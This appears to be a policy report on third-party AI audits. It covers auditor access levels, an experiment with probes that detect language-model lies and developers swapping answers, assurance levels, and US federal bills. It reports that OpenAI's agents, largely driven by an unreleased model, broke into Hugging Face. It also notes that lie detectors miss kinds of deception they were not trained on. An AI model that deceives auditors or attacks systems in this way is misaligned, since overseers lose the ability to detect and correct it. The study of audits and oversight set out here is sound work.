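METR's investigators read the reasoning of OpenAI's agents but could not run the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Other auditors face similar limits and disagree with companies about which are acceptable.

Researchers usually describe access on a scale. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and the values it computes while producing an answer. With grey-box access, the auditor can examine only some of these internal workings.

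Auditors have good reasons to want access to more than a model's answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

Companies object that access can expose trade secrets and personal data. Outsiders have used even ordinary black-box access to work out details of a model's design, extract text it was trained on, and train competing models on its answers. Leaked weights would be worse, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

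Outside evaluators have often had little time to test models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. Evaluators reached the models through an API, a connection that lets software send questions and receive answers. Some could use versions without the usual safety filters, or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

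### An experiment with three kinds of audit

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps an auditor compared with data and computing capacity. They used a probe in place of a human auditor. The probe is a small neural network that takes in whatever an auditor could get from a model and produces the audit's answer. They trained it on cases with known answers, then scored it on new ones.

They repeated this 64 times for each of many combinations of the three resources. Data meant the number of queries to the model, and computing capacity meant the size of the probe. The lowest level of access included only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score or probabilities behind the answer. Later levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

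The first task was to estimate a fairness gap:

fairness gap = |share of group A that gets a yes − share of group B that gets a yes|

If hiring software advances 40 percent of men and 25 percent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. New York City's impact ratio divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on artificial data. They rewarded some for a wide fairness gap and penalized others for it, so that the gaps varied. The probe then estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's answers, which an auditor can see without looking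 inside the model.

The result for computing capacity may not apply to real fairness audits, because an auditor could subtract one group's approval rate from the other's, which takes almost no computing. The number of queries would still matter. If about half of each group is approved, a sample of 50 people per group measures the difference with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, the standard error falls to 1 point.

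### When the company swaps the answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, a trick similar to the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests.

The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and made the swaps hard to spot by using substitute inputs that each resembled the real one and produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

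With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind each answer improved the result by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output improved it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, probably because that layer retains details of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

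The access an auditor needs also depends on the developer's skill. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the confidence, the numerical score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. An auditor with modest access may therefore catch only developers who cheat carelessly.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four language models that anyone can download (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", were true. Sometimes its instructions told it to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

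The table gives average scores across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer made a large difference, and the next five added very little. A probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

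These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested it on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. On these, the average score with full access and the most data was 0.67, down from 0.99. When the model deliberately picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the probe did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More training data often worsened its performance on new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

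A lie detector may miss a kind of lie it wasn't trained on, and auditors can't know in advance how a model might deceive them. A company could therefore give an auditor complete access and still receive a clean report on a deceptive model.

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues also looked for different combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. Where such combinations exist, an auditor can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another.

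For Mistral, for example, the largest probe scored 0.85 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. It scored 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities but no hidden layer. A company that refused to show an auditor the inside of this model could offer more transcripts instead. This would not quite work for Llama, where the scores were 0.94 with the hidden layer and 0.92 without it. In the manipulation task, no amount of data could replace access when the auditor had only yes-or-no answers.

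Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and companies will negotiate over all three resources. That seems sensible, but Mistral and Llama differ, so an access rule based on tests of one model could give auditors too little access to another.

The experiment has other limits. The audits were simulated, and the researchers could score them only because they already knew the true answers and had full access to every model. Most of the models were tiny networks with five inputs. The language models were much larger, but the researchers tested them on only one audit question, using a benchmark. Better methods might get more out of the same resources, so a low score doesn't prove an audit is impossible. The broad finding that the most useful resource depends on the question is more reliable than any particular number.

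### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues first ask how much confidence an audit should provide, and then what the auditor would need to provide it. Their four AI Assurance Levels cover access to the company as well as to its models.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the system | Standard tests over a few weeks found no sign of a certain dangerous ability |
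| 2: moderate | Some internal workings of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, safety documents, and interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its release rules in the cases examined |
| 3: high | White-box access to all models, any process or decision, and continuous monitoring for years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company did not hide any training run above an agreed size |
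| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and surprise visits by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to deceive |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which auditors can already reach, as a minimum for frontier AI in general. They estimate very loosely that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. They want the leading developers, whose systems are likely to pose new risks first, to reach level 2 soon, at a cost of $1 million or more. They leave open which companies should eventually face the higher levels, which could cost several million dollars a year.

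Level 1 is a low bar, similar to the few weeks of API access that OpenAI was already giving some evaluators in 2025. It can't reveal gaps between a company's documents and its practice, which the Illinois audit is supposed to find, so a credible audit under that law would need something close to level 2.

Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to know that nothing important is missing from what they receive. This is very hard, because an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. Auditors would also have to keep checking, since a company could change its systems the day after an inspection. The evidence they need most is often what would do the most damage if it leaked, a problem arms inspectors know well.

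In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Embedding auditors in a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do, is one way to move toward level 3, but at level 3 auditors would also have authority to examine any system or decision. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

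### Auditing the whole company

An audit that assesses one model correctly can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The auditor may examine a safe public product while the company runs a riskier version internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Safe parts may become dangerous in combination, for example when software links a chatbot to other programs and lets it work for hours. Or the company may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed.

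The Hugging Face breach supports the case for auditing unreleased models as well as public products, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. Even an accurate audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company has not disclosed. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules. Few organizations have all the necessary skills, so a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

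This breadth is justified for companies that could cause a catastrophe in several ways. It would be excessive for the bank's loan software, where an auditor mostly needs to know how it treats applicants.

### Findings that expire

Under the same proposal, each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers use the system. If one of these changed significantly, the finding would automatically lose its status until someone reviewed it.

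Auditors would check different things at different intervals. They might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and each new model when the developer releases it. Software would continuously monitor things that can change within hours, such as filters and the API's behavior. The yearly audits in Illinois and under the EU's Digital Services Act are frequent enough for reviewing management and safety culture, but a developer could release several models between reports.

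The main difficulty is deciding which changes to a system should cancel an audit finding. If every small update did, nobody could rely on audits for long. But a company could gradually weaken its safeguards through small updates if only major releases counted. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold yet.

### What companies are willing to show

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, divides outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Some confirm a developer's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Others use the assessor's own methods to look for problems the developer missed. A third kind adds expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons, so it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

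The Forum would match an auditor's access to the purpose of the audit. An auditor who repeats a test may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, while one who reviews a safety argument mainly needs documents. Independent testing requires more time with the model, and possibly a version with little safety training. In every case, the Forum wants companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect their training data and model weights.

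This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' finding that different audits need different resources. But the Forum mostly lets developers decide what is necessary. Auditors often discover what they need only after they have started, so Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to widen an inquiry. The Forum also gives a reason for deeper access when it concedes in its own report that documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work but reveal less about how they perform in practice.

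### Showing secrets safely

Some ways of protecting a company's secrets during an audit are simple. An auditor can work at the company's offices on a monitored computer, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. A company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it.

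Other methods rely on hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. The company loads its model, and the auditor loads the test. The hardware then publishes the result with digital fingerprints of the model and the test. The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the company can't train its model to pass because it never sees the questions. Users could later verify that they are using the model the auditor tested.

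Sealed hardware could also help auditors detect swapped answers. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the auditor needed internal data to notice that an answer belonged to a different input. If sealed hardware could certify where the answer came from, the auditor might need less access to the model's internals.

The technology isn't ready for the largest models. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar method, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, are still too slow for the largest models. Both methods also work best for tests specified in advance, so they can't replace an investigator who notices something odd in a log and asks an engineer about it.

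### What a law would have to specify

A law that promises auditors "access" without defining it leaves the most important decisions to later negotiations. The experiment and the assurance levels suggest that legislators should first decide what question they want auditors to answer.

| Audit question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the software treat groups differently? | Many answers or complete decision records, with data on people's group membership |
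| Do the answers come from the system that customers use? | Scores and internal data, or certified hardware |
| Can a criminal get around the safeguards? | The system as sold, plus a version without safeguards to show the worst case |
| Does the model deceive people? | Some internal data and examples of many kinds of deception |
| Did the company keep its safety promises? | Logs, decision records, and interviews with staff |
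| Is the company hiding a dangerous system? | Records of all major computing use, authority to look anywhere, and protection for whistleblowers |

The law would also need to address how much access an auditor gets. A company could grant API access but limit the auditor to 100 queries, which would leave a large margin of error in a fairness audit. It could also allow unlimited queries but give the auditor only a week. Fixed numbers in a statute would soon become outdated, so a public body could set minimum queries, computing power and time for each type of audit, and revise them as models change.

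Existing laws mostly define an auditor's access in general terms. Illinois gives auditors whatever is "reasonably necessary", and the Meta settlement used similar wording about verifying compliance. These terms can cover evidence that legislators did not foresee, but auditors and companies will sometimes disagree about what they include. A judge could settle such a dispute in the Meta case, but the Illinois law provides no quick way to do so, and an auditor who depends on the developer for future work has little reason to go to court.

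Brundage and colleagues recommend fast, independent mediation for disputes over access. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards already allow. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors can give no conclusion on whether a company met a duty if they explain why. If a missing conclusion counted as a failure whenever the company had withheld evidence, companies would have less to gain from refusing access.

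## Bills in the US Congress for a federal AI regulator

Even an auditor with full access can only write a report. Stopping a company from releasing a model that the auditor considers dangerous takes legal power. Several bills that members of the US Congress proposed in 2026 would give the federal government that power, but none had become law by early December.

According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department has already shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, using an export law that was not written for that purpose. The bills would set rules for who decides whether to shut down a model, what they have to prove and who can overrule them.

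### How the bills developed

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would have centralized oversight in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, and relied on transparency and audits. It also included a voluntary federal program for testing models, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

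In July the two turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the new bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and one of them is losing control of a model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill.

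Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Two stricter proposals have since appeared: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

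Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

| Bill | Who evaluates | Who could stop a model | State law |
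|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bill | Outside evaluators, who need no license | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators with a federal license | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
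| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

The proposals have changed most in how they treat state law. The June draft would have overridden state rules on training, evaluating and releasing models for three years. The July FRONTIER Act set no time limit on its override and barred states from regulating third-party auditing, so it would probably have ended the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit. It did not override general consumer protection laws, including the kind California is using against OpenAI.

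In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By December, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills all took that approach. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable political shift.

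### Licensed evaluators

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes in detail how a federal system could work. The revised bill keeps the same basic parts: a regulator in the Commerce Department, private evaluators and a power to block dangerous models.

The July text puts a new Under Secretary for AI Security in charge. It places the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which in the previous three years took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. "Large" developers below that level need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, and their auditors need no license.

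A very large developer must hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a license, the IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It then judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor could pass a developer that made very weak promises, as long as the developer kept them.

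The IVO is entitled to access the company's staff, systems and unredacted records as far as its work reasonably requires. It reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and must describe any limits on its access. Federal officials can read the full report on request and can review whether the company removed too much from the public version. Illinois officials have no explicit right to do either.

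The company still chooses its IVO, which creates the usual conflict of interest. The July text includes two safeguards against this. An IVO loses its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the company ignored its warning about the problem. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the text doesn't require anyone to order new assessments regularly or at random.

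However, the July text shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so a careless IVO would owe nothing. The shield might attract good organizations that fear of lawsuits would otherwise keep out of a small market, but a careless IVO would face almost no penalty except losing its license.

Companies face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that refused an IVO access for 30 days could owe $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Disobeying an order to stop a model could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

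### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for models, under which a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it, as with a new medicine. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that all AI companies, including those that had not volunteered, should have to accept truly independent monitors.

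Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone uses them, including the companies' own employees. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this provision, Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI without relying on older laws that don't mention AI agents. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities or require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

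### A failed test a week before release

The burden of proof can decide what happens to a model. Suppose a company plans to release a model next Monday, and an evaluator has just given 40 people with no training in biology two days to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half of them used the model, and half used only a search engine. Experts judge 7 of the 20 plans made with the model workable, compared with 2 of the other 20.

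The company replies that the public version will have a filter that blocks most such requests. It adds that if the model made no difference, chance alone would still favor it by this much about 6 percent of the time. Officials weigh both sides and estimate a 5 percent chance that the release would lead to a catastrophe.

If the law requires approval before release, the company has to persuade the regulator, and with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe it probably can't. The company doesn't release the model on Monday and instead spends six weeks improving its filter and repeating the test with more people. A slow or understaffed regulator would only prolong the wait, because the company can't release the model without approval.

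Under a law like Anthropic's bill, the government would have to go to court. American judges in civil cases usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the judge wants proof that a catastrophe is probable, a 5 percent chance is far too low. Even a probable catastrophe might not count as imminent, since a criminal could need months to turn a plan into a weapon. The government's lawyers would also have to collect the data, find experts and get a ruling by Monday, or the company would release the model on schedule. A later order could still shut down a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not one whose weights the company had published.

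Which outcome is better depends on what each mistake would cost. To keep the expected loss as low as possible, officials should block the model if:

chance of catastrophe > cost of a needless block ÷ (cost of a needless block + cost of a catastrophe)

Suppose a needless six-week delay costs $300 million and a catastrophe costs $30 billion. Blocking the release then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 percent. At a 5 percent chance, releasing the model has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, while blocking it has an expected cost of $285 million. A 50 percent threshold would make sense only if the two mistakes cost the same.

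Regulators can also be too cautious. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the release would have an expected cost of $30 million, and refusing approval to avoid it would impose a loss of almost $300 million. Officials have some reason to refuse anyway, because the public will blame them for a disaster but may never notice that a useful product arrived late.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act falls between these two systems. The government has to justify stopping a model, but it can act first and prove its case afterwards. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

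The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show "adequate evidence". The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order can replace it for up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew the final order only with a new finding. The company can't challenge the order in court until it is final, except on constitutional grounds. A judge can then overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

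The outcome would also depend on how a judge reads "imminent". The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A judge could conclude that only the risk has to exist now, and that the catastrophe itself can be months away or unlikely. On that reading, the virus test might be enough to justify an order.

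### Objections to licensing and audits

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written in 2023 during the first wave of calls to license AI, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether companies could comply with such rules and whether compliance would reduce the harm. Their co-author Inioluwa Deborah Raji had earlier proposed a national oversight board for AI audits, so the paper is not an attack on regulation in general.

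Guha and colleagues begin with the fear in 2010 that amateurs would use synthetic biology to build viruses at home. The feared disasters did not happen. The researchers doubt that language models add much to what a would-be terrorist could find in a library, and note that smaller programs of other kinds can also predict toxic chemicals. Controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might therefore prevent more harm than licensing language models.

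That is still a good argument about biological weapons, though models have become far more capable since 2023. It is weaker when the model itself does the damage. For example, no supplier of raw materials could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Their objection about vague standards has held up better. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might have to compare faster drug research with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises a similar problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which relies on evaluation and audit methods that do not exist yet.

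The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains why methods for outside assessment are hard to develop. Tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, nobody can fully predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. The paper was published alongside a list of eight factors that effective outside assessment will require.

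In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom replies with the idea that first inspired California's law, which is to rely on a competitive market of verifiers instead of perfect rules. The threat of losing its license would make an independent verification organization (IVO) somewhat accountable for results, but catastrophes are rare, so a poor IVO could keep its license for years before anything went wrong.

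Vague standards cause the most trouble when every model needs approval, because officials would then have wide discretion over every release, whereas an emergency power would not affect most releases. A licensing law could reduce the problem by starting with the few dangers for which evaluators already agree on a test and adding others later.

Expertise is also scarce. Guha and colleagues found that no federal agency was well placed to audit AI and that ensuring the independence of private auditors is notoriously difficult. They advised against a new super-agency, preferring reports of harmful incidents and public oversight of private audits. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this advice, but the SAFE AI Act would need many more government experts.

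Audits are expensive, but companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier could easily afford them. If a year of assessments cost $10 million, that would be 0.1 percent of the $10 billion such a company has spent on AI. Delays could cost far more, especially under the MONITOR Act, where even a safe model has to wait for approval.

Guha and colleagues also warn that regulation can protect powerful companies from competition. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. A company that already has an approved model and a large legal department may not object to a licensing process that delays its rivals.

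The July FRONTIER Act's thresholds exempt small competitors but leave the same kind of gap as in Illinois. Even to count as "large", a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing would therefore need neither an auditor nor an IVO, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. Basing the duties on spending alone would close this gap and still exempt most start-ups, since few spend $1 billion on AI.

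### The danger of a powerful regulator

An official who can stop a model can also use that power against a company the president dislikes. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, and under the July FRONTIER Act a company could lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the order was justified. The risk of such an order might make companies eager to please the government in other ways.

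The usual reply is that the government already has such power and that a law would limit it. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The July FRONTIER Act goes further. It would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and inform Congress of every order within three days.

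These limits would help, but an official could avoid them by giving a different reason, such as export control. Earlier review by a judge would be a better safeguard. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately and require a court to examine the evidence within, say, two weeks. This would protect the public in the meantime, and a company facing a political attack would not have to wait for a final order before a judge reviewed its case.

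### Starting with outside evaluators

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposed in September that the government first give outside evaluators a secure place inside AI companies, without waiting for Congress. The evaluators would investigate incidents and continuously monitor how the companies work, since companies make many dangerous decisions long before a release. They could not stop anything themselves, but they would have a direct line to officials who could.

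Leicht gives several reasons for choosing private organizations. They have expertise that the government lacks and already work with the companies' safety teams. Several departments are competing for control of AI policy, and private evaluators could serve whichever wins. They would also keep some distance between political officials and the daily work of private companies. Leicht worries that a large role for national security agencies would move power out of reach of democratic oversight.

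The plan would at first rely on informal pressure. The White House would tell companies what it wanted, and they would probably agree rather than risk a fight. Leicht admits this is objectionable and would prefer a law, but did not expect Congress to pass one in time.

The argument about the order of events is convincing, because officials who can stop a model but don't understand it will either hesitate or overreact. Better evidence would have helped in the virus example, whoever had the burden of proof. But evaluators who depend on a phone call from the White House are in a weak position if the president loses interest or is friendly with the company. Leicht also accepts that evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, and that the government will eventually need its own experts to oversee them.

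### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto them, so a bill to create a federal regulator will still need Republican support. Of the three leading bills, the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the others have none.

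That bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, companies would not be subject to the full system until September 2028.
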